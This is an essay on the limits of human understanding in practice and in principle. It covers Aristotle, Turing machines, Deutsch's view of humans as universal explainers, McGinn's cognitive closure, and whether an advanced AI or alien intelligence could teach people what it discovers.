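# What humans can know in practice and in principle, and whether a more advanced intelligence could teach us what it finds

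## What people can know in practice and what they could know in principle

Human knowledge has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years, while the minds people are born with have, on the usual view, changed little. This contrast raises an old question in philosophy and cognitive science about how far human understanding could go. It also raises a newer question about whether a more advanced intelligence, artificial or alien, could teach people what it had discovered. Both questions depend on the distinction between a mind's practical capacity and its in-principle capacity. Practical capacity is what a mind can know or do within a lifetime, with the knowledge, tools and teachers it has. In-principle capacity is what it could come to know or do given unlimited time, memory aids and the best possible teaching.

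What people can know in practice depends on when and where they grow up, even if what they could know in principle is the same. Suppose a couple living today could adopt a newborn girl from 50,000 years ago. She goes to nursery, learns to read at five or six and comes to like science. If she has the same inborn abilities as her classmates, she could become a physicist. Suppose also that hunter-gatherers from her time raise a boy born this year who would otherwise have become a physicist. He learns to track animals and make stone blades. He never writes an equation because nobody around him can write, although he was born with the ability to learn physics.

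The story assumes that the two children start out alike. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2001), in *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies*, held that human "hardware" has changed little in 40,000 years, while the "software", meaning learned patterns of thought and behaviour, varies with the society a child is born into. (Discover's *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation* attacked his later version of the claim, about DNA.) The gap between people's capacity and their use of it was already a puzzle in 1870, when Alfred Russel Wallace observed in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* that people with the simplest ways of life had brains hardly inferior to a philosopher's, far more than he thought natural selection could have given them. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, argue that ways of life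 gradually became less tied to individuals' inborn capacities, in part through cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves until no one could have invented it alone.

The adopted girl's success shows only that people of her time could have learned what other people later found out, because everything on her school syllabus came from human minds. It does not show whether a human of any period could learn what a different kind of mind finds out.

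### Two meanings of "can"

Whether people could do calculus 50,000 years ago can be answered "yes" or "no", depending on what "could" means. Aristotle made this distinction in *On the Soul*, in the fourth century BC, by describing three senses in which someone can be called a knower. In the first sense, a person is a knower simply because human beings are capable of having knowledge. In the second, she is a knower because she has learned grammar and can use it whenever she likes, if nothing prevents her. In the third and fullest sense, she is a knower because she is recognising a letter A at this moment.

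The untaught child and the idle grammarian both have knowledge only potentially, but they need different things to make it actual. The child needs instruction, which involves a long series of changes from one state to its opposite. The grammarian only has to think about the matter, and Aristotle thought it as odd to say that this alters her as to say that building a house alters a builder. He was also unsure whether learning from a teacher should count as being acted upon, since he could describe it as developing into something one already has the power to become. In his terms, the girl and the boy of the thought experiment were alike as untaught children and differ in what they have since learned.

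A third traveller, a trained physicist sent back 50,000 years as an adult, would still know physics but would have no laboratory, library or colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires that everything needed for a serve be in place. Likewise, the physicist keeps the general ability to do most experiments but lacks the specific ability.

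On one account, a person can do something relative to a chosen set of facts if doing it is compatible with those facts. The boy can do calculus relative to his biology, but not relative to his biology and upbringing together. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that logical compatibility is too weak. Speaking Finnish without having learned it involves no contradiction, so logic alone does not explain why someone who never learned Finnish can't speak it. The objection seems right, and the account needs a stronger notion, perhaps compatibility with the way people in fact acquire languages. Even so, what a person can do still depends on which facts we hold fixed. When we ask what people can do in principle, we hold fixed the kind of mind they have and let time, tools and teachers vary, whereas when we ask what they can do in practice, we hold all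 of these fixed.

### Hard limits, soft limits and scaffolding

Limits on understanding can also be hard or soft. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) compares a hard limit to a wall, where no amount of further effort helps, and a soft limit to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the one before but there is no particular point at which progress has to stop. The paper quotes Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who expected every advance in science to make the next one harder.

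Boudry and colleagues also ask whether the limits in question are those of an unaided brain or of a person with outside aids. Most difficult thinking relies on aids such as writing, notation, instruments, computers and other people. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but detectors turn it into something people can see, so whether humans are cut off from it depends on whether detectors count. Other people may be the most important aid. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community as a whole does.

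Multiplication is a small example of scaffolding. To multiply two 20-digit numbers on paper, a person writes one above the other and multiplies each digit of the upper number by the last digit of the lower one, carrying as she goes. These 20 small products give one row. She does the same with each remaining digit of the lower number, shifting each new row one more place to the left, and then adds up the 20 rows. The whole job takes 400 single-digit products and a long addition, but she only has to keep two digits and a carry in mind at any moment, because the rest is on the page. With some patience, she will finish within an hour.

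The steps are the same and no harder when she works in her head, but she must remember the 40 digits she started with and a running total that grows to about 40 more and changes with every row. Few people could do it. Even Zerah Colburn, an American boy who toured Europe as a calculating prodigy in 1812, multiplied two four-digit numbers instantly but hesitated once both were above 10,000, according to MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*.

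Zacharias Dase, a German who gave public exhibitions of mental arithmetic in the 1840s, went much further. His best-known times give a rough estimate of how long each small multiplication took him.

| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Dase's time | Seconds per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 54 seconds | 0.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 6 minutes | 0.9 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 3.2 |

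The last column is only a rough gauge, because these are four feats by one man, who may well have used shortcuts. Still, this looks like a soft limit. The individual products did not get harder as the numbers grew longer, but each took him nearly four times as long at 100 digits as at eight, presumably because he had much more to remember. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated that a person skilled at calculation could have done the 100-digit problem with pencil and paper in about half the time.

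Most people find the bare-brain version practically impossible, but they can do it with a pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow abilities, which a person has through her internal make-up alone, from wide abilities, which also depend on her surroundings. The pencil gives people a wide ability without changing their brains or their narrow abilities.

People can easily mistake what they cannot know in practice for what they could never know in principle. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and wrongly conclude that humans, whose brains evolved to handle medium-sized objects at low speeds, will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. The aliens judge the brain alone and overlook what mathematics, instruments and the work of many generations would add to it.

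### Turing machines and what "universal" means

If scaffolding can extend a mind this far, is there anything such a mind could not reach? The theory of computation provides the most precise version of this question.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in a 1936 paper. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine, according to a fixed table of rules, which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A few simple rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops.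 This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Turing modelled the device on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Its finite set of states represents the person's limited memory, and its tape represents the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that in his original design, some squares of the tape hold the answer and others hold rough notes to "assist the memory". *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* summarises his argument that machines of this kind could do anything a human being can do by following a definite method. This claim is about what "definite method" means, so it has no proof in the ordinary sense, but mathematicians generally accept it.

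He also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of all the others without any change to its own rules. Someone writes a coded description of another machine on its tape, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine then works through the description and produces whatever the other machine would have produced. This is why one laptop can run both a chess program and accounting software.

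The proof allows the machine as much tape and time as it needs, but real machines have limited amounts of both. A computer with room for 1,000 digits cannot even write down the product of two 600-digit numbers, though it could with more memory. Time is also a limit. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, a computer that tried every route at a billion routes a second would need about ten thousand times the present age of the universe. Better methods solve many far larger cases, but no known method is fast on all of them. There are also questions that no Turing machine can answer, however much tape it has. Turing proved that no such machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit would apply to an alien or artificial intelligence that works by computation as much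 as it applies to us.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing says that human brains are universal in Turing's sense and so can run any program. He adds that time limits what people can do in practice, since two people can have only so many conversations before they die, and nobody could finish some travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. He means that speed and memory are the only limits on the programs a brain can run, and that technology can add to both.

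A person can run a program without understanding it. A clerk could carry out a Turing machine's rules by hand for a month without any idea what the machine was computing.

### Four degrees of taking up a finding

The clerk's position suggests that "learning" a finding can mean several things. Suppose someone says that if ten people at a party all shake hands with one another, there will be 45 handshakes.

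**Checking** is confirming that the finding is true, which a guest could do by having the ten people shake hands and counting. **Following** is going through each step of an argument for it. For example, the first person shakes nine hands, the second adds eight new handshakes, the third adds seven, and so on down to one, for a total of 45. **Grasping** is seeing why the result holds. Each of the ten people takes part in nine handshakes, which makes 90, but this counts every handshake twice because it involves two people. **Extending** is using the idea on a new problem, such as counting the matches in a football league where each of 20 clubs plays every other once at home and once away. Someone who has grasped the idea will multiply 20 by 19 and see that there is no need to halve the result, because each pair of clubs plays twice, so the answer is 380 and not the 190 that someone who had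 only memorised the rule would get.

Whether an advanced intelligence could teach us what it finds may depend on whether we mean confirming a result, following its proof, grasping the main idea or extending it. If the intelligence gave us a proof ten million steps long, and the proof was formal, meaning written so that a computer program can check every step, people could confirm the result by running the program. But a reader who spent one minute on each step, eight hours a day and every day of the year, would need 57 years to follow it. She might still grasp the main idea if the intelligence could explain it in a few pages. Whether she could then extend it would depend on how much of the method those pages covered.

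People can also follow a theory and use it well without it ever feeling natural to them. Boudry and colleagues call the ability to state and use a correct theory representational access, and an intuitive grasp of what the theory says imaginative understanding. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one the way they picture a cube. In quantum mechanics, they say, a beginner can do little more than trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before calculating it. This kind of intuition can therefore grow with practice, at least up to a point, though even people who teach the subject may never fully acquire it.

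### Four views

Thinkers disagree about which of these limits matter. Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds instead that some truths require concepts our kind of mind can never form, a limit he named cognitive closure. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees believes something similar. On a more practical view, the real limits are time, memory and the length of some explanations, whether or not any concept is beyond us. Another view is that checking can substitute for understanding, so people could safely rely on a finding they will never understand.

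## The view that humans can understand anything that can be explained

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch disputes Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he says, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers that no better than an appeal to the supernatural, and says we might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone. The passage appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where readers objected to it in several ways.

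### The argument about hardware

In his interview with Patel, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software halves. The hardware half builds on his claim that only speed and memory limit the programs a brain can run. He says no alien or AI could keep an advantage in either, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

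Turing's original argument concerned a person following a definite method, so it does not obviously cover aliens. Deutsch's work in physics extends it to them. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes his principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. An alien's brain is a physical object, so a universal computer could simulate its thinking too. Quantum computers can do some jobs faster, but in principle they cannot compute anything that other universal computers can't. Deutsch says he has proved that Turing's conjecture holds in physics if quantum theory is true.

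Deutsch argues that if an alien had an organ of thought that humans lack, an artificial device could give humans the same ability. The organ would be one more part of a brain, and would affect the other parts by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of certain chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could be connected in its place in a person born without it. Deutsch applies this argument to love as well as to mathematical insight. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch makes the same point about Data, the android in *Star Trek* who gains emotions when someone plugs in a chip. He says the chip could contain only more circuitry of the kind Data already has.

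This step assumes that signals and chemicals are all that matters about a brain part. The psychologist Pinker doubts this for feelings, since a machine might solve every kind of problem without feeling anything. The assumption seems safer for understanding, at least if we judge understanding by what someone can explain and work out.

### From running programs to explaining things

Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, which could run any program that fitted in its memory but explains nothing. When Pinker asked what it would take for a universal machine to converse, solve physics problems and change a baby, Deutsch answered that it would mainly lack knowledge. People can program such a machine to speak any language, but it has no language built in.

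He says something similar about chimpanzees in Harris's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge of how to learn language and form explanations, though only some kind of microscopic surgery could put it there. If so, chimpanzees already have nearly all the hardware they need for quantum theory, and what makes humans special must be their software.

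Deutsch therefore needs the further premise that the program running in human brains can create any explanation that any possible mind could create. Some of his admirers overlook this. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, for example, derives people's universality directly from the thesis that Turing machines can compute anything computable. Another defender, who writes on LessWrong as alanf, points out that Deutsch distinguishes the two ideas. In the book, Deutsch allows that there could be levels of universality below that of a universal explainer, but he "tentatively" assumes there are none, because the abilities that make someone a person all seem to have arrived together in humans.

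He supports the premise in three ways. The first comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) infers that every thinking being, human or not, must create explanations in fundamentally this way. He includes any artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks as people do, but not a chess program, which only searches for a fixed goal. But two minds that both guess and criticise could still differ in which guesses they are able to make.

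Deutsch also compares thinking with evolution, the only other process known to create knowledge. In Naval Ravikant's *David Deutsch: Knowledge Creation and The Human Race* (2023), he observes that bombardier beetles evolved to squirt boiling water at their enemies. Squirting cold water is somewhat useful, and each rise in temperature makes it more useful. Evolution never produced an animal with an inborn ability to make campfires, because half a campfire is useless. A person can imagine the finished fire and then work out how to make it. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that being universal means being able to "get to any idea" and criticise it. The campfire example shows that thinking can reach some ideas that evolution can't, but it gives no direct evidence that thinking can reach every idea.

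His case depends mostly on his third argument. He told Naval that assuming a more powerful way of creating knowledge than ours is equivalent to invoking the supernatural. An obvious reply is that quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, so something could be beyond us in the same way. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees explain nothing, whereas humans have already made the jump to explaining things in general. This may be true, but the evidence is limited because humans are the only explainers we know of.

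When Patel asked what could prove him wrong, Deutsch conceded that no experiment could, because his view is a philosophical theory. He argued that anyone who says a problem is insoluble owes an explanation of why. Mathematicians can explain why some questions are insoluble, but even those questions need not stop us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they would make fewer predictions. His argument is a good answer to someone who says a particular problem is insoluble, but a weaker one to someone who says only that such problems may exist. Deutsch also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. The same seems to apply to human creativity, which he agrees is still unexplained.

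### Why prehistoric people could not have followed quantum computing

If human software is universal, Deutsch has to explain why people did so little with it for so long. He answers that they lacked the right culture. He asks Patel to imagine a foreigner who knows physics, mathematics and logic but speaks no English, the standard language of quantum computing. Once she learns English, she will find the subject as easy as anyone else does. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear, as Deutsch supposes prehistoric people did, would have to learn far more, including new habits of argument and many other features of a civilisation, before he could make any sense of a lecture on quantum computers.

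Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that humans had lived in something like that world for nearly all of their existence. They had the capacity to understand, he said, but "their culture was wrong."

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch gives a darker account of how this happened. He argues that early people must already have been creative, because nobody can copy a complicated new skill such as fire-making without guessing what each step is for. Yet almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. If people had used their creativity to invent things, each invention would have made others possible and progress would have sped up. He concludes that their societies suppressed new ideas in children so thoroughly that, as adults, they could no longer conceive of improvement.

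His main evidence for this suppression is the lack of progress it is meant to explain, which could have other causes. He mentions one, population size, which the writer Matt Ridley emphasizes, but doubts that it was ever the biggest factor, since ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world of its day. His claim about quantum computing could hold even if this history is wrong, because it requires only that early people had brains capable of learning the subject and lacked the culture that would have let them.

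### Adults who cannot read a form

Patel's main objection to the theory of universal explainers is based on people alive now. He cites a survey of American adults in which 21 to 24 per cent scored at the lowest level of literacy and, by his account, could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He suggests that the theory fails if these adults cannot explain quantum computing.

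Deutsch accepts that some people have brain damage so severe that they could not learn such tasks without physical repairs. But if the figure is as high as 24 per cent, he says, the cause is "definitely not hardware". He compares these adults to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents him from learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn.

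Patel was not persuaded and asked why people would choose lower test scores and worse-paid jobs, and why identical twins who grow up in different families have such similar IQs. Deutsch replied that a correlation does not reveal its cause. Parents might, for example, unknowingly respond to some inborn feature of a child. In Walker, Pinker grants that genes can affect test scores indirectly, perhaps through a child's appearance or choice of surroundings, but he thinks the twin results are too significant to dismiss.

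The Mandarin example shows that a person can fail to learn something her brain could handle, but not that this happened to the adults in the survey. The size of the group does not settle the matter either, since short-sightedness is at least as common and is a physical fault of the eye. Even if Patel were right about some individuals, an alien could still teach humanity something that only a few people were able to learn. The example is also a weak guide to the alien case, because we know that human brains can manage Mandarin, which over a billion people speak, but we do not know whether they could manage an alien's theory.

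### The notebook and the finite brain

Several readers on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that working through a computation is not the same as understanding it. One gives the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and follows three short rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The first rule applies when m is zero, the second when only n is zero, and the third when neither is. A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The reader says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute A(5, 5), which is unimaginably larger, and still have no sense of what the answer meant. People can also understand things without computing them. Anyone who studies the third rule can see that the values grow so fast because it uses one value of the function as the input for another.

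Deutsch would probably agree. In *The Theory of Everything*, a chapter of an earlier book, he says that understanding depends on having the right concepts and theories rather than on knowing many facts. No astronomer could memorise every recorded planetary position, but many understand planetary motion as well as anyone does, because one fairly simple theory covers it. The notebook objection therefore barely affects his careful statements, but it does count against a looser argument in the 2019 essay, where he says that any universal computer can emulate any other and "hence" human brains can think anything an AGI can. A person who emulated an AGI by hand could know as little about its thoughts as the clerk knew about what the Turing machine computed.

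Another objection is that no brain is universal, because a universal Turing machine needs unlimited memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a machine could do in theory with how well it performs. Computers that are universal in theory still differ greatly in what they can do. Deutsch acknowledges in Walker that real computers only approximate the ideal, but says the one he is using behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as the task does not exhaust its memory. Likewise, a brain can take on larger tasks if it has access to more paper or more chips. This answers the objection in principle, but the time and memory required may be enormous.

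A subtler version of the objection comes from a LessWrong reader, who notes that we cannot wipe a brain and reload it. Some inborn structure, perhaps in how we use language or categorize experience, might therefore permanently limit what we can understand. More memory would not remove that limit. Deutsch would have to allow for replacing or supplementing the structure itself, and it is then less clear that the resulting understanding would be ours.

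### Does an upgrade count as teaching?

In his conversation with Harris, Deutsch imagines an alien whose knowledge takes up a terabyte, while a human brain can hold perhaps 100 gigabytes (both figures are illustrative). He says people could enlarge their brains with implants and would then be able to understand all of the alien's explanation. He regards this as continuing what people have done for thousands of years with language and writing.

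One of the LessWrong readers accepts most of this but thinks it misses the point. If someone slowly added hardware to the reader's brain, until it felt like part of the same mind, the reader's future self could come to understand anything but could not come back and explain it all to the present one. Similarly, the reader could not explain to a kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies about semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate some of the symbols, but would not know what they were for and could not rederive a forgotten rule.

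The comparison also supports Deutsch's view, because the child did eventually learn group theory. We would normally say that teachers taught it to the same person, even though her brain had grown and changed a great deal. All learning changes the brain, so a learner can end up different and still have been taught.

A better test may be how the person came to understand. Deutsch told Naval that learning must always be a creative act in the mind of the learner. Suppose a physicist receives an implant that adds only memory, and an alien spends ten years explaining its theory to her. She guesses wrongly, asks questions, corrects herself and finally sees why the theory holds. The alien has taught her, and the implant has only stored information, as a notebook would. Suppose instead that the implant comes with the theory already in it, and she wakes from surgery able to explain and use it. She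 may well understand the theory, but by Deutsch's account she has not learned it, because she did none of the guessing.

The hardest case is an implant that gives the physicist a new faculty, such as a kind of mathematical insight no human has ever had, which she then uses to learn the theory from the alien. This is similar in some ways to a deaf child learning to speak after receiving a cochlear implant. The child's parents do teach her, though they could not have taught her that way without the device. The alien also teaches the physicist, but only after surgery has given her a different kind of mind. In-principle capacity holds the kind of mind fixed, so it includes what she could learn with extra memory but not what she could learn only with a new faculty.

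If surgery counts as a way of coming to understand something, then Deutsch's chimpanzee can also understand quantum theory in principle, and chimpanzees no longer differ from us in the way his argument requires. Otherwise, he cannot rely on surgery to supply concepts that human minds might lack. His best reply is that a chimpanzee needs a new program, whereas a human needs only more memory and speed for the program she already has. But this assumes that the human program is already universal, which is the point in dispute.

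Some of his sympathisers extend the idea of an upgrade further. A review on Fourmilab includes "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools with which humans might one day explain everything. If our descendants count as our tools, then humans can understand whatever their successors understand, and we learn almost nothing about ourselves from the claim. alanf argues more carefully that AGIs will exist only if people know how to write them, in which case people could simulate them, and memory and speed would not limit human understanding. But people can make a mind without being able to follow its thoughts, as parents have always done with no theory of how a child's brain works.

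### What the hardware half establishes by itself

Someone could accept everything Deutsch says about hardware but reject his premise about explanation. They would still have to accept that people could perform any computation an alien can, or build a machine to perform it, given enough time and memory. This rules out the version of Rees's view that Deutsch describes to Patel, in which aliens might have hardware adapted to certain concepts that no addition to our brains could match. It also means that if an alien's finding rests on a chain of definite steps, people could in principle check each step and, with enough patience and memory, follow the whole chain.

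Understanding the finding and extending it, however, depend on the concepts people can form. One LessWrong reader imagines building a vast computer to simulate a human being down to the smallest physical detail, and says they still would not understand it in the usual sense. People might simulate an alien physicist in the same detail and watch every signal in its brain as it made a discovery, without learning what it had discovered.

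## The view that some truths are closed to human minds

Several well-known thinkers believe that there are concepts people could never form, however much time, memory or good teaching they had.

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In 1950 nobody knew how parents pass on traits to their children, but this was a problem, because people solved it once Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, points out that the idea closely follows Chomsky's theory of language. On that theory, children learn to speak so easily because they are born ready for grammars of a certain kind, and could not pick up a language of another kind in the same way. Chomsky thinks people also have an inborn "science forming faculty",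 which puts some theories within their reach and others permanently beyond it. Alien scientists with a different faculty might find theories that we never could.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness. He argued that anything that learns must have some built-in structure, since bricks have none and learn nothing. He found it hard to see how a mind could have such a structure without being limited in what it could believe. Fodor also held that people are born with all their basic concepts and can only combine them, so the concepts a true science needs may not be among the possible combinations. Vlerick finds this account of concepts hard to believe, because it implies that Aristotle was born with everything he needed to form the concept of a proton.

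Vlerick accepts that the mind's structure limits how people can think about the world, but not that it must limit which parts of the world they can think about. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses coordinates, while the other divides space into frames, divides the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and so on. The creature that uses frames might never understand coordinates, yet it could locate the same points just as precisely. If an alien's theory were like the coordinates, people might never think about it as the alien does, but the alien could still teach them an equivalent theory in human terms. Vlerick claims only that the mind can have a structure without any truths being closed to it. His example does not show that every truth has an equivalent people could understand.

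### McGinn's argument about mind and brain

Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot reach a particular truth. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" "cannot extend to a grasp of P" or to an understanding of T. A property can be closed to one kind of mind and open to another. Electrons, for example, are presumably closed to monkeys but open to us. A property that is closed to some minds is still real. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some other kind of mind could solve it, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. An alien could have something to teach us only about relatively closed problems.

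McGinn's example is the property of the brain that explains why its activity produces conscious experience. He assumes that this property exists, because otherwise consciousness would be a kind of miracle, and considers how people might discover it. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but not with how these depend on the brain. If they look at the brain itself, they find only things arranged in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any arrangement that would make it clear why somebody feels pain. The remaining option is inference, which is how scientists arrived at the idea of molecules, by imagining much smaller versions of the objects they could see. But scientists need new properties only to explain their data, and McGinn argues that purely physical properties will always be enough to explain what anyone observes in a brain, so studying brains would never lead them to the property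 that explains consciousness.

He also argues from bats, which navigate by echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would cover the bat's experience too, and he thinks nobody could understand that part of the theory without knowing what the experience was like. In his view, humans cannot form a concept of that experience, just as a man born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red.

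In McGinn's view, a theory of consciousness could be beyond us even if it were simple. He suspects that it is fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He expects that descendants with much larger brains would be just as baffled if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He can just about imagine a mind that relied on neither and thought about brains the way people think about numbers. An alien with such a mind might find the theory obvious, but if McGinn is right, it could not teach us the theory, because understanding it would require a concept we cannot form.

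The step about inference seems open to doubt. Researchers who study brains also ask people what they are feeling, so their data include reports of experience as well as physical measurements. A theory that connected the two might need exactly the property McGinn is looking for. He may be right that nobody will find it, but he has not shown that introspection and perception must fail together just because each fails alone. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, the philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu (2016) raises a different difficulty, which is that McGinn's argument makes P a non-spatial property. This is hard to reconcile with McGinn's insistence that P is an ordinary part of nature. Philosophers usually call Descartes's theory of the soul unnatural because it denies that anything spatial could explain the mind.

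### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in two senses. McGinn wants to show that people lack representational access to the true theory of consciousness, meaning that they could never state it and use it correctly. But much of his evidence concerns imaginative understanding, as when he writes that the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when he thinks about how matter could give rise to mind. Vlerick and Boudry reply that people might one day have the correct theory and still find it baffling, as they do quantum mechanics.

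A simple case shows why quantum mechanics is so hard to picture. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, and it arrives 25 per cent of the time when either route is open on its own. Each route has a number called an amplitude, which can be negative (in general it is a complex number). When both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes and square the result to get the probability that the particle arrives. If both amplitudes are 0.5, they add up to 1, and the particle always arrives. If one is 0.5 and the other is −0.5, they add up to 0, and it never arrives, although it sometimes would if either route were closed. Common sense suggests that it would arrive 50 per cent of the time in both cases.

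A student can learn to do this sum in a few minutes, but it gives her no picture of what the particle did. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with the full theory, so they have representational access to the quantum world, even if they lack imaginative understanding of it. Boudry and colleagues add that there is more than one way to write the theory. One version replaces amplitudes with quantities that are closer to ordinary probabilities but can be negative. It makes the same predictions but encourages different intuitions, so a learner who struggles with one version might do better with another.

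The charge is fair wherever McGinn relies on how mysterious consciousness feels, as he does when he challenges readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery. It has less force against his claims about where concepts come from. Physicists formed the concept of an amplitude, strange as it is, but McGinn claims that people could never form the concept of P, even on paper. Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted his argument for closure, not closure itself. Their distinction still matters for teaching, because if an alien's theory were like quantum mechanics, people could learn to use it, and perhaps extend it, without ever finding it natural.

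### What nobody can teach a cat

The limits of other animals may be the most persuasive reason to take closure seriously. No teacher, however good, could teach a cat calculus. Human brains came from the same evolutionary process. As Pinker has argued, there was no selection pressure for the brainpower to understand the whole universe if our ancestors could have just as many children without it. If every other species has such limits, it would be surprising if ours had none.

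Rees's comparison with chimpanzees is an argument of this kind. In the version Deutsch describes, aliens are to us as we are to chimpanzees. Deutsch dismissed the comparison as an appeal to the supernatural. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* reports that Rees also challenged Deutsch's optimism at a meeting in Switzerland.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz applies the argument to machines in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). He says that nobody expects us to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us. He estimates that a honeybee has about a billion synapses (connections between brain cells), a cat ten trillion and a human 100 trillion. He expected language models to overtake humans on a comparable measure within a few years and then keep growing.

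These numbers could support either side. A cat has ten thousand times as many synapses as a bee, yet neither can learn calculus. Humans, who can, have only ten times as many as a cat. Another tenfold increase might add as much understanding again, or perhaps, as Deutsch believes, our ancestors crossed the only threshold of this kind.

Schwartz also gives an example from his own field, where physicists identify short-lived particles called top quarks from the debris they leave when they decay. Physicists traditionally look for particular signs in the debris, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data, without being given the underlying theory, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few understandable quantities from the network, but using those quantities alone never works as well as using the full network. Schwartz concludes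 that the network has a qualitatively different way of understanding the data. But its advantage might also come from thousands of small patterns, each of which a physicist could understand if she had time to study it. In that case, she would be limited by her memory and would not need any new concept.

Schwartz was responding to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its understanding on to a person. He likens this to a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity, so a scientist who teaches a child has not taught a different kind of mind. This is a good point, and it applies equally to the adopted girl from 50,000 years ago. But it doesn't establish whether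 machines' minds are, or will become, different in kind from ours, as ours are from those of cats.

### Whether language sets humans apart

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people's ability to ask about almost anything undermines the argument from animals, since cats do not wonder about calculus. He imagines a library that holds every possible book. One of the books must be the best short statement, in plain English sentences, of the solution to the problem of consciousness. He asks why people couldn't understand the whole book if they can understand every sentence in it.

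One answer is that a reader might not be able to learn some things even from the best possible book about them. The library must also hold the best book about what it is like to see red. A woman born blind could follow the grammar of every sentence in it and, if McGinn is right about such cases, still not know what seeing red is like.

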